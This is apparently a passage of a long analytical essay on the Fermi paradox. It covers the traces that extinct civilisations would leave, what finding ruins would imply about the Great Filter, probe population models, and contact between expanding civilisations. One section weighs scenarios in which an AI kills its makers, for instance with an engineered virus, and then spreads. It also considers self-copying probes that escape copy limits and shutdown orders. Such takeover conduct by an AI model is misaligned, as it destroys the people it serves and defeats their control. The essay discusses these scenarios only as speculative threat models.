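| Nuclear war | Gamma-ray flash, glowing air, lost ozone, dust | Up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | Gases from decaying bodies | 1–30 years |
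| Runaway self-copying nanomachines | Dusty air and deserts of tiny machines | Over 1,000 years |
| Industrial pollution | Artificial gases in the air | 10–100,000 years |
| Colliding satellites | A ring of debris around the planet | Up to 100,000 years |
| Nuclear waste dumped in the star | Unusual elements in its light | Over 100,000 years |

Most of the longer-lasting signs are ambiguous. A living civilisation could also dump nuclear waste in its star or fill its orbits with debris. Artificial gases are more useful because some break down much sooner than others. If only the long-lasting ones remain, production has stopped, but the civilisation may have cleaned up its industry rather than died out.

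The signs of a nuclear war are more specific, but very hard to detect. The flash from all the nuclear weapons on Earth would have to be about a billion times more energetic to be detectable from outside the Solar System. The dust would be easier to see, but an asteroid impact could also raise it. Stevens and colleagues conclude that astronomers would need to observe several signs in quick succession to identify a nuclear war.

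Even if the Galaxy has had a million civilisations, as in Rahvar and Rouhani's main case, only one would die every 5,000 years. Signs that last five years would be present somewhere in the Galaxy 0.1% of the time, while signs that last 100,000 years would be present in about 20 places at once. A traveller who saw a war 10,000 light-years away and set out at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 110,000 years after it happened, long after all the signs of war in the table had faded.

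### Would we notice the dying first?

Astronomers often discover unusual objects before typical ones. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although less than 1% of stars are in that phase, because giants can be seen from much further away. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, expects that the first civilisation we detect will probably also be unusually "loud", giving off an exceptionally strong signal, and that this may be a brief phase near its end.

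The distance at which we can detect a source grows with the square root of its brightness, so the volume of space we can search grows as brightness to the power of 1.5. Let η be the share of all civilisations' time that they spend in a loud phase, and B how many times brighter they are during it. Then, if η is small,

loud civilisations detected ÷ quiet ones detected ≈ η × B^1.5

We should detect more loud civilisations than quiet ones if each is loud for a millionth of its lifetime and its output during that time is over 10,000 times its usual level. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would be loud for about four days, and at 10,000 times its usual output it would use 1% of its lifetime energy in that time.

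That example assumes every civilisation has a loud phase. If only one in a hundred does, it would have to use about a fifth of its lifetime energy in the four days, and if only one in a thousand does, it would have to use all of it. Kipping's example of the loudest thing humanity could do is a global nuclear war, but that would release far too little energy. Stevens and colleagues estimate that the world's nuclear weapons hold about 10¹⁹ joules, roughly what humanity uses in a week or two, whereas one per cent of 10,000 years' energy would be a century's worth. A war could still stand out in gamma rays, where quiet civilisations might emit almost nothing, but the model gives little reason to expect that the first civilisation we detect will be one like ours destroying itself.

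By contrast, *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) advises astronomers to look for very long-lasting traces, such as giant structures and probes, many of which would have outlived their makers. Kipping's formula can be used to weigh the two approaches. A trace that lasts a million times as long as another is just as likely to be found if it is 10,000 times fainter. The better approach also depends on how the lifetimes of traces vary. Under Lindy's law, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) shows that if traces follow this rule, the first one we find need not be very long-lived.

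### Why a ruin would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) takes up Hanson's argument that life elsewhere would be bad news, and hopes that probes find none on Mars, living or extinct. If life had started independently on two planets around the same star, its origin could hardly be the improbable step that explains why we see no other civilisations. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, because they would show that more of the steps that led to us are easy.

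Bostrom doesn't discuss ruins, but his argument applies to them even more strongly. The ruins of an independent civilisation would show that every step leading to technology had happened at least twice.

Suppose that, having taken the silence into account, we think there is a 90% chance that the filter is early, before our stage, and a 10% chance that it is late. We then search some set of worlds for ruins. If the filter is early, the chance of finding one is 1 in 10,000. If it is late, the chance is 1 in 10. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply each starting probability by the chance of the find:

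- late filter: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- early filter: 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009

The first number is 111 times the second, so finding a ruin would raise the probability of a late filter from 10% to about 99%. Finding nothing would lower it only to about 9%, because we would probably find nothing whether or not there is a late filter.

The starting figures are only illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the ratio between the two chances of finding a ruin, which is 1,000 here. If the ratio were 100, finding a ruin would raise the probability of a late filter to 92%, and if it were 10, to 53%. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption may already believe in a late filter, and would then learn less from a ruin.

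The calculation also assumes that we can recognise a ruin with certainty, which the geological record makes doubtful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that we would mistake something natural for a ruin. Almost every apparent ruin would then be a mistake if the filter is early. Finding one would raise the probability of a late filter to only about 55%. A strange layer of carbon and metals should therefore worry us much less than a machine buried on a moon.

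### A shared origin

Mars and Earth have exchanged rocks, so life on Mars might be related to ours, and we would then learn little from it about how easily life starts. This is a good reply to the argument from microbes but a weaker one to the argument from ruins, because even if the two planets had shared their first microbes, complex cells, animals and technology would still have evolved separately on each.

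The makers of a ruin could share even more of our history. Wright points out that someone who finds an old artefact in the Solar System should consider whether its makers came from Earth, or from Venus or Mars when those planets were more habitable. If an earlier species on Earth made it, we would learn that animals here had produced technology twice, but nothing new about how easily life or animals evolve. A large filter could therefore still lie in the distant past.

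Abandoned colonies could also mislead us. A civilisation that settled a thousand systems and then died out would leave a thousand ruined worlds, but technology would have evolved only once. Its ruins would also show that it had got further than we have, by learning to travel between the stars.

### A filter between life and intelligence

Bostrom accepts that the filter could lie between simple life and intelligence, in which case finding microbes would not mean that we are doomed. Suppose we split the 90% for an early filter into 45% for the origin of life and 45% for the steps from simple life to technology. Finding microbes that arose independently would practically rule out the origin of life as the filter. If the find were equally likely under the other two possibilities, the chance of a late filter would rise from 10% to only 18%. Finding a ruin would rule out both early possibilities,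 so the same reply would not work there.

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, 2020) consider how telescopes might locate the filter. If planets with simple life greatly outnumbered those with complex, oxygen-producing life, the filter would probably lie between those stages. They imagine a space telescope studying 60 habitable planets. If it found no life, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such planets have life. If it found life on all 60 but no technology, the same limit would apply to technology.

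But 5% of a billion habitable planets is 50 million, so even the second result would leave room for a Galaxy crowded with technology. The telescope also could not distinguish a planet where intelligence never evolved from one where it had died out long ago. Finding a ruin would be so informative because it would show which of these had happened.

### If some universes are simply friendlier

Verendel and Häggström tested Bostrom's argument more formally. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, use three unknown probabilities: *r*, that simple life starts on a suitable planet; *s*, that it goes on to produce a civilisation like ours; and *q*, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. If there are N suitable planets, the chance that we see no one is

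(1 − *rsq*)^N

so with a huge N, at least one of the three probabilities must be tiny. When Verendel and Häggström treated them as unrelated, finding life elsewhere raised their estimate of *r* and lowered their estimate of *q*, as Bostrom expects. Finding a civilisation like ours lowered *q* much further.

Verendel and Häggström then supposed that a universe is either good at producing complexity of every kind or bad at all of it. In the extreme case, *r*, *s* and *q* are equal, so finding life raises the estimate of all three and becomes good news for us. They consider this version too extreme, but show that the result also holds for slightly less rigid ones.

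The comfort is very slight, though. They suggest that N is about 10²². If the three probabilities are equal, each must still be no more than about one in 20 million to explain the silence. A discovery might raise our estimated chance of success towards that limit, but the limit is still dismal. Life elsewhere would be really good news only if we had misunderstood the silence, perhaps because successful civilisations are hard to see.

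### What the dead could teach

A ruin would be bad news mainly because a civilisation had arisen there, and much less because it had died. If civilisations arose at a steady rate for ten billion years and each lasted 100 million, there would be 99 dead ones for every living one, so the first one a traveller found would almost certainly be dead. How long it had lasted and what had ended it would matter much more than the fact that it had died.

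Finding living civilisations would be more encouraging, at least about survival. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that if technological planets are common, the filter is probably in our past. That would be true of a filter that kills civilisations, but not of one that only keeps them at home.

Bostrom still wants us to explore Mars, partly because we could learn about the dangers ahead even from bad news. A danger can explain the silence only if it stops almost every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse that takes a few thousand years to recover from would only delay expansion. Bostrom's main candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and almost none survives. If several independent ruins pointed to the same technology, we could try to avoid it, and might then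 have better prospects than the civilisations that had no such warning.

That hope is weaker if ruins are common, because many of the dead civilisations would have had ruins to study too, and the knowledge didn't save them. It may also be impossible to tell what killed a civilisation. Plutonium-244 could be evidence of a nuclear war for hundreds of millions of years, but in the rock, an engineered disease that killed only its makers might look the same to geologists as an ordinary extinction.

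## If AI destroys its makers, what would later arrivals find?

Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that the deadly technology Bostrom has in mind is artificial intelligence. If he is right, the Galaxy should contain many ruins. But unlike nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, AI might outlive the people it kills and settle other star systems itself.

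### A filter within two centuries

Garrett thinks the danger starts before AI is more capable than its makers. Rival groups will probably use it as a weapon, and decisions made at machine speed could turn a dispute into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligent AI might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. A species with settlements on several planets would be safer, because if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. But on Earth, AI is advancing much faster than spaceflight, and Garrett expects the same everywhere, so disaster usually comes before a species has settled other planets. He estimates that a civilisation is detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

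To compare this with the silence, he uses an optimistic version of the Drake equation. The Galaxy gains 0.1 habitable planets a year, and one in ten of them eventually produces a technological civilisation, so a new one appears every century:

N = 0.01 × L

With L between 100 and 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, and present radio searches would probably miss them.

This is weak evidence for a short L, because N would be the same if civilisations were a thousand times rarer and lasted a thousand times longer. A civilisation could also survive after it stops being detectable. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shortens the time in which our searches could detect a civilisation.

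Garrett's figures imply that 100 million civilisations have arisen in our Galaxy, one a century for ten billion years, and that all but one or two are gone. About 40,000 would have died within the past four million years, recently enough for an expedition to have some chance of finding objects on their planets.

### Why a capable AI makes a poor filter

The standard objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers could expand in their place if it can travel, so the Great Filter would have to stop the machines too. An AI able to replace its makers could presumably also run mines, factories and rockets. Garrett himself writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. Yet he concludes that both the makers and their machines perish, and the only reason he gives for the machines perishing is a war that destroys both.

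His own numbers make this a serious problem. If AI outlived its makers and spread in only one case in 10,000, then 10,000 expansions would have started in our Galaxy. The chance of there being none reaches even 5% only if the share of civilisations whose machines spread is below about three in 100 million.

The objection also weakens the case for settling other planets as a safeguard. Distance would help protect settlers from a war or a virus on another planet, but it would do little to protect them from an AI that can follow them.

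Whether AI could explain the silence therefore depends on what it does once it has taken over.

| What the AI does | What a later frontier meets | What the silence would require |
|---|---|---|
| Fails or stops with its makers | A ruined world | Practically no AI can keep itself going alone |
| Stays at home | A quiet civilisation of machines | Practically every surviving AI declines to spread |
| Spreads quietly | Worlds that look untouched, some with a small probe | Probes stay few and hidden for billions of years |
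| Fills or destroys what it reaches | Another expanding civilisation, or the ruins it has made | Such AIs are very rare, have not arrived yet, or hide until they attack |

### An AI that fails with its makers

An AI might be able to design a deadly virus but unable to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. It would then stop soon after they died. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev describes the threshold it would first have to cross, where machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves, compute for centuries and launch probes to nearby stars without regular supplies from the home planet. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold. He places the filter before it, one step later than Garrett does, so a civilisation could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still never reach the stars.

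This can explain the silence only if the disaster comes before the threshold in almost every case. That is plausible for wars and accidents, because nobody plans their timing. It is much less plausible for a deliberate takeover, because an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them.

The machines might also stop without any violence. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that intelligent species die out because they have too few children. He forecasts that the world's population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and that women will eventually average 1.35 children each, which would leave about 10 million people by 2550 and 10,000 shortly after 3000. If the average fell to 0.6, the population would fall to 10,000 by 2434. Machines would do more and more of the work, but Dougan expects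 them to remain tools and to stop working when the last person dies.

The forecast assumes that no group keeps having larger families. A community of 10,000 people that grew by 1% a year would number about 200 million after a thousand years. Dougan's assumption about the machines is even stronger. By the end, the machines would have run most of the economy for centuries, and people who knew they were dying out would have had plenty of time to leave instructions. If one of them told a capable machine to preserve human knowledge or carry human embryos to another star, that machine would still have work to do after its makers were gone.

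Dougan also infers from the silence that machines will never become conscious, because we would otherwise see them colonising the universe. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, just as plants don't need to be conscious to reproduce. The universe would also be just as silent if nobody else had ever built a machine.

Later arrivals would usually find a living planet with very faint ruins. A civilisation that died within two centuries of its first radio signals would have built little on other worlds, where ruins last longest. The arrivals would find it hard to tell that AI had been involved. In rock millions of years old, geologists might not even be able to distinguish a sudden end from Dougan's thousand-year decline.

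The planet might also have produced another intelligent species by then. The physicist and novelist David Brin points out that small mammals survived the disaster that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and that their descendants built a civilisation about 65 million years later. In *Xenology*, he suggests that other planets could recover at a similar pace, because a species that destroys itself is unlikely to exterminate its equivalent of mice. However, if small mammals must pass through several hard evolutionary steps to produce a technological species, Earth's recovery was unusually lucky.

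### An AI that stays at home

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in a Russian science newspaper that AI could suppress expansion without destroying anyone. According to Ivliev's summary, Popov argues that civilisations hand more of their large decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage. If the main reasons for crossing the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would find them unconvincing. *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) also lists conquest among the motives that Popov thinks such an AI would reject.

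Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on what the AI wants. Even an AI with no interest in glory could want a backup in case something destroyed its home, and a backup would be very cheap. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light, or three million metres a second, has a kinetic energy of

E = ½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

That is about as much energy as humanity now uses in two or three seconds. It doesn't include losses at launch or the energy needed to stop, but even a thousand times as much would be less than humanity uses in an hour.

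Ivliev turns this into a simple test. Let V be the value the civilisation places on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge, *p* the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys everything at home, and *c* the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. If V is on the same scale as the cost, backups are worthwhile when

pV > c

He imagines sending one probe to each of 10,000 nearby stars over 10,000 years. If the civilisation used 10¹⁶ watts, a few hundred times what humanity uses, the probes would account for about one seven-billionth of the energy it used in that time, so almost any wish to survive would justify sending them.

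But besides using energy, an AI that sends copies of itself to other stars risks creating a rival, because it can't supervise the copies and one of them might change and come back. Ivliev proposes limiting how often probes can copy themselves and letting the sender shut them down. But a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away, so a cautious AI could reasonably decide that the backups were more dangerous than the catastrophes they insured against. An AI whose only goal was a task at home might not care about surviving once it had finished.

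Popov's explanation is therefore plausible for any one civilisation. It is more plausible for AI than for biological settlers, because Hanson's argument that a few dissenters can start an expansion fails if one AI controls every launch site. The number of independent decisions about whether to expand might then fall from billions per civilisation to one.

But that still leaves 100 million decisions in our Galaxy on Garrett's figures. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recalls Brin's 1983 point that one exception among a vast number of civilisations is enough. In 2014 Wright and colleagues, whom Kipping cites, used the term "monocultural fallacy" for relying on explanations that need everyone to behave alike. To escape the objection, Popov would need to show that very different makers nearly always end up with AIs that want the same thing, or at least that none of the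 AIs wants anything from other stars.

Ivliev considers two reasons why an AI that outlives its makers might not expand. Under the transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. Under the aestivation hypothesis, they wait for the distant future, when a colder universe will let them compute more efficiently, though critics dispute the physics. Neither hypothesis rules out sending a few probes in the meantime. An AI that plans to use distant matter later also has a reason to claim it before cosmic expansion carries it out of reach.

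An expanding civilisation that reached such a world would find working machines. Their makers might be dead, but in Popov's version they could just as well be alive, having left the large decisions to AI.

### An AI that spreads quietly

Ivliev thinks machines past the threshold would spread inconspicuously. Their probes would carry archives, genomes or embryos, stay dormant most of the time, avoid worlds with life and use little local material. At 1% of the speed of light, they could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. If each successful probe built only two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

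Ivliev concludes that old civilisations past the threshold probably never existed within reach of us, since we have found none of their probes. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the probes would be very hard to find. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a small, dormant probe is somewhere in the Solar System, and a 1% chance that we would have noticed it by now if it were there. Finding nothing lowers the 50% only to 49.7%. Ivliev acknowledges that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped and that we should interpret their failures carefully. Thorough searches of the Moon, the asteroids and other places where small objects can last would be a much better test.

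Expansion also stays quiet only if the limit on copying keeps working. If there are a billion probes, the limit must fail in fewer than one in a billion of them, or we should expect at least one to start multiplying freely. Its descendants would soon outnumber the probes that still obeyed the limit, unless something stopped them.

If the limit held, a later expanding civilisation would pass many worlds that seemed empty, or seemed to have life but no civilisation, even though someone had been there before. The makers' home planet might be in ruins while a probe 50 light-years away held their entire history, from which later arrivals could learn far more than from the planet's rocks. That would depend on whether an AI that had destroyed its makers still saw any reason to preserve their records.

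### An AI that fills what it reaches

An AI that uses everything it finds would be an expanding civilisation like any other, and its territory would contain the ruins of its makers' home world. Turchin (2018) argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that any alien intelligence whose light could have reached us is most likely an AI. Another civilisation that met such an AI's machines might not be able to tell from their behaviour whether the makers were still alive.

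Such expansions could explain the silence only if something later removed them. Chyba and Hand suggested that mutated probes might prey on the others, which could remove them if the predators were able to catch them. Wiley doubts that they could, but allows that a predator might overtake the leading probes in a single direction if it stopped less often to copy itself.

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) models what happens behind the frontier with the equations biologists use for foxes and rabbits. At each star, prey probes multiply up to a ceiling, predator probes multiply by consuming them, and some of both travel to neighbouring stars. The simulation covered 500 stars in a broad ring of the Galaxy that includes the Sun's orbit. In the basic run, the two populations rose and fell about every nine million years and then settled. By Forgan's equations,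 each star ends up with roughly 1,000 prey and 430 predators, but could support 20,000 prey if there were no predators. When Forgan varied the resources from star to star, the populations kept fluctuating, but plenty of prey survived.

Forgan concludes that predation doesn't explain the silence. But his growth and death rates are invented, and a thousand small probes could be in the Solar System without our knowing. His result is therefore a better objection to the idea that predators would wipe out the probes than to the idea that predators would make the probes hard to notice.

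Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a more basic problem. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutated probe could presumably still build copies of itself from asteroids. Let *x* be the number of original probes and *y* the number of predators. Chen and colleagues write

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the rate at which the originals copy themselves, β measures how much predation harms them, δ measures how much it feeds the predators, B is the rate at which originals mutate into predators, and γ is the rate at which predators break down. The new term, Ay, represents predators built from raw material. If A is greater than γ, the predators multiply even without prey. Once *y* exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline and eventually die out. The predators then fill the Galaxy instead, about as fast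 as the originals would have.

This result might change if engineers added a safety feature that stopped probes from gathering material once they had mutated too far to recognise one another. Chen and colleagues warn that linking recognition to gathering makes it more likely that a single mutation will affect both and create a predator that can live only on other probes. The populations would then cycle or level off, as in Forgan's model. Designers who left out the safety feature would therefore be more likely to fill the Galaxy with machines than those who included it.

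An expanding civilisation can also die out behind its frontier. Brin's *The 'Great Silence'* (1983) considers settlers who exhaust each system and die there while others move on. Only a thin shell of systems is active at any time, so the number of active systems grows with the square of the frontier's radius, while the number of ruined systems grows with its cube. Machines that consumed all the useful material in a system and then stopped would leave the same pattern. A later civilisation could find thousands of stripped systems around a single extinct origin. Our asteroid belt appears intact, which suggests that no expansion of this kind has passed through the Solar System since it formed.

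### An AI that destroys others

Brin also considers "deadly probes", which seek out other civilisations and destroy them. They are usually called berserkers, after the machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction novels. Someone might release them by accident, or a paranoid species might send them out to eliminate future competitors. In a version Brin credits to the novelist Gregory Benford, the probes multiply until they fill the Galaxy, then wait for radio signals from a new civilisation and attack it with powerful bombs.

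Brin notes that all the evidence fits the idea that hostile civilisations kill the others soon after they discover radio. Life and intelligence could still be common, and travel could be easy. This explanation needs only a few hostile civilisations, whereas explanations based on restraint need every civilisation to hold back.

Earth's history rules out some versions of the berserker hypothesis. Earth has had life for more than three billion years and an oxygen-rich atmosphere, detectable from a great distance, for hundreds of millions. Probes that attacked every living world within reach would have had plenty of time to attack this one. To fit this history, berserkers must wait until a planet develops technology, even though it would be safer for their makers to sterilise planets long before anyone there could fight back.

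Our survival since the invention of radio is weaker evidence. If we have been noticeable for a century and probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, only probes within about nine light-years could have reached us by now, because our signal would take nine years to reach them and they would need another ninety to get here. Even if they travelled at almost the speed of light, the limit would be about 50 light-years. We can therefore rule out a network with an alert probe at every star, but not one with outposts several hundred light-years apart.

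Berserkers that attacked only after detecting radio signals would leave a pattern very like the one Garrett predicts, with living planets whose civilisations all ended within a century or two of their first broadcasts. Later arrivals would have to look for signs of an attack from space to tell the two causes apart, and they might not have long to look if the berserkers detected their signals too.

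### How much a silent sky can tell us about AI

The silence doesn't help us judge whether AI is more often safe or dangerous. A civilisation that kept control of its AI and then expanded would be just as easy to see as an AI that killed its makers and expanded. If neither has come here, we have some evidence that both are rare, but none about which is rarer. The sky would look the same whether an AI had failed along with its makers once or 100 million times.

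Even the limit on how often AI spreads depends on how many other civilisations have built it. If our Galaxy has had 100 earlier civilisations, and each had a one in ten chance of producing machines that spread everywhere and stayed, the chance that none did is about one in 38,000. If there were no earlier civilisations, we should expect an untouched Galaxy. So someone who thinks we may well be alone, as Sandberg and colleagues do, can also believe that AI nearly always destroys its makers and then spreads.

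Selection effects weaken the limit further. Suppose there are two universes in which civilisations arise equally often in free galaxies. Destructive AIs have taken 1% of galaxies in one universe and 99% in the other, and nobody like us can evolve in a galaxy they have taken. In both universes, everyone who asks the question lives on an untouched planet. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only civilisations at our stage in the reference class, our survival so far gives us no reason to think we live in the safer universe rather than the other. Under the self-indication assumption, our survival favours the safer universe by 99 to 1, because that universe has 99 times as many civilisations in our position. Searches for waste heat in other galaxies avoid part of this problem, but they would miss AIs that spread without producing detectable waste heat.

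Grace argues that the self-indication assumption favours worlds in which a great many civilisations reach our stage and practically none expand, which would put the Great Filter ahead of us. Even someone who accepts this argument can't conclude from it that AI will kill us. An AI that outlives its makers and spreads would not fit such a world. One that dies with them would fit, but one that keeps them safe at home would fit equally well.

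## What happens when an expanding civilisation reaches someone else?

Most models of expansion don't cover what happens after contact. In the grabby aliens model, frontiers stop where they meet, and whatever was already living inside a territory plays no further part. The outcome of contact depends on what the arrivals want and how much stronger they are. Microbes can't resist at all and a civilisation on one planet hardly can, but another expanding civilisation may be an equal.

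### Living worlds

A civilisation that reaches a living world could leave it alone, study it, alter it or use it up. Most living worlds may have only simple life, so the choice depends mostly on what microbes are worth. In *Cosmos* (1980), Carl Sagan wrote that if Mars has life, even if only microbes, we should leave the planet to it. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay has argued that we would owe Martian microbes more than that, and should warm Mars so that they could spread. People who think that only beings that can feel have moral claims see less reason to spare microbes, although microbes are scientifically interesting and may evolve into something else.

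An expanding civilisation would give up very little by leaving living worlds alone. If one star in a hundred has a habitable planet, and one habitable planet in a million has life, sparing every living world and its star would mean giving up one star in 100 million. Even if every habitable planet had life, it would mean giving up only one star in a hundred. A civilisation that cared about living worlds at all would therefore probably spare most of them, but one that wanted only to use as much matter as possible would not.

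Leaving a world alone also keeps the other choices open. The arrivals could still use it a million years later, but they could not bring back a biosphere they had destroyed. Even a visit to collect samples might introduce microbes that outcompete the native ones. Caleb Peppiatt's *The Case Against the Stars* (2026) objects to irreversible steps in particular. It argues that we should not seed other star systems with microbes, found colonies that can expand by themselves or release self-replicating probes until someone has demonstrated robust limits on the suffering that could follow.

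That concern comes from what life is like for many animals. If a pair of fish produces a million young and the population is stable, only about two of them live to breed. Most of the others starve or get eaten soon after hatching. If such lives contain more pain than pleasure, arrivals who found a planet full of wildlife would have a reason to alter it or even end life there. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. Settlers might, for example, carry wild nature to planets that had none. But many people care deeply about humanity's spread, so Tomasik proposes a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering don't oppose colonisation and get stronger safeguards in return.

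Ćirković draws the opposite lesson in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. If humans stay at home and die out, wild animals will go on suffering, on Earth and wherever else they exist, and we won't be there to help. This is a reason to go only if the travellers would help. They would also have to work out which creatures suffer. This is already hard with insects on Earth and would be harder with animals that share no ancestry with us. It therefore makes sense to study a living world from a distance first, though any suffering there would continue in the meantime.

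### Quiet civilisations

A civilisation on one planet could do almost nothing against hostile arrivals. Arrivals that turned a third of the light from one Sun-like star into power would have about six trillion times as much as humanity uses now. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that any advanced civilisation will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals. Both aims give the arrivals some reason to interfere, because the residents might become rivals and their planet has resources. But the planet would add very little to what the arrivals already have, and they could prevent rivalry by keeping watch and stopping any launches.

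The astronomer John Ball suggested in 1973 that advanced civilisations may have set our part of the Galaxy aside, much as we set aside a wilderness, and may be keeping out of sight. Hart objected that this "zoo hypothesis" would require every group with access to Earth to comply at all times.

Thomas Hair of Florida Gulf Coast University replied that one very early civilisation could make the others comply, as Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes. Conditions suitable for intelligence may have existed for five billion years, and Hair simulated when civilisations would arise during that time. Even in a crowded galaxy, the gaps between the first few were as long as geological epochs, so the first might have a head start of 100 million years. In a later model by Hair and Andrew Hedman, settlers whose ships travel at 1% of the speed of light cross the Galaxy in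 under 50 million years. The first civilisation could be everywhere before the second arose, and could teach or force each newcomer to leave the others alone. It wouldn't have to survive, as long as its successors kept the rule.

Forgan's simulations, published in 2017, suggest that getting the whole Galaxy to follow one rule would be difficult. Under most of his assumptions about how often civilisations arise and how long they last, several separate groups formed, each free to develop its own customs. A single group covered the whole Galaxy only if civilisations were numerous, lasted several million years on average and arose no more than a few million years apart. Hair's long gaps between civilisations help the first one to get everywhere before anyone else, but they also mean that it must keep its rule in force for tens of millions of years with no successor to pass it on to. Machines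 might manage that, but they would also have to keep out probes from other galaxies, which would be possible only if defenders have an advantage over attackers.

The zoo hypothesis does unusually well under the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA raises the probability of theories with many civilisations, but for most of them, the fact that we see nobody else lowers it again. This doesn't count against the zoo hypothesis, which predicts that we will see nobody. Suppose we give the hypothesis a prior probability of one in 1,000, and it implies 1,000 civilisations at our stage in a region where the alternative implies one. SIA raises its probability to about 50%. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only civilisations at our stage in the reference class, its probability stays at one in 1,000.

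There are good reasons to give a low starting probability to the hypothesis that powerful beings control what we see. Almost any observation could fit it, and it becomes less likely the more closely we look at the sky, because those beings would have to hide more. If we sent out self-replicating probes and nobody stopped them, we could practically rule it out.

### Why frontiers see each other late

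A fast frontier arrives soon after the light that reveals it, and two frontiers moving towards each other get even less warning. Suppose two civilisations start at the same time, D light-years apart, and both frontiers move at a fraction *s* of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the frontiers meet halfway after D/(2*s*) years. Light from the start of one expansion reaches the other's frontier after D/(1 + *s*) years, because the light and the frontier are moving towards each other. The share of the time before the meeting that is still left when they first see each other is therefore

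(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

For two civilisations that start a billion light-years apart, this gives:

| Frontier speed | Time until the frontiers meet | Warning at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 333 million years |
| 0.9c | 556 million years | 29 million years |
| 0.99c | 505 million years | 2.5 million years |

Each side gets even less warning if settled regions take a long time to look different, as in Olson's model. With a delay of 200 million years, frontiers moving at 0.9c would meet before either side saw any change in the other's territory.

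The home worlds would find out even later. Light from the start of one expansion takes a billion years to reach the other's home world, so frontiers advancing at 0.9c would meet 444 million years before either home world knew the other civilisation existed. No central government could decide between war and peace, so the settlers or machines at the frontier would have to choose for themselves or follow instructions their makers wrote before knowing they had a neighbour.

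### The case that fear leads to war

The philosopher Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that settling space could make annihilation more likely. Torres assumes there are no aliens and writes about humanity's descendants, but much of the argument also applies to contact with aliens. Settlers on different worlds would change their bodies, minds and beliefs until they could no longer understand one another's intentions. Each group would arm itself in case another attacked, and the others would see those weapons as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

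On Earth, people escape the dilemma by accepting a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks distance makes such a government impossible in space. A message takes about 20 years to reach the nearby star Gliese 581 and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so any police would arrive far too late. Deterrence would also fail, because a victim with billions of possible enemies could not tell who had fired, and because new weapons often appear before defences against them. A civilisation that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

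Branwen's *Colder wars* (2009) had already argued similarly that attackers could throw asteroids from many directions, and that their victims could neither retreat and regroup nor strike back. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that we might need a government able to prevent galaxy-wide disasters before the first ships leave. If these arguments are right, they undermine the claim that we have a duty to settle space so that humanity survives, which is one of three arguments for settlement listed in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Ćirković considers Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed, and worries that such scepticism about settling space could delay or prevent a flourishing future there.

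The argument for striking first is weaker at a border between two expanding civilisations. The victim would have one obvious suspect, and each side may hold thousands of galaxies or more, so a first strike would probably leave most of the enemy alive. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) argues against attacking because survivors may retaliate and neighbours may intervene.

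### Could defenders make conquest worthless?

In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg agrees with Torres that mutually assured destruction doesn't work at large enough scales. But he lists other things that could prevent war, including an advantage for defenders and a scorched earth strategy, in which defenders destroy whatever the attackers came for.

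Suppose attackers have a chance *p* of winning territory worth V, and defenders can ruin a share *k* of it first. For an attacker who wants only the territory, war pays if

*p* × (1 − *k*) × V > cost of the war

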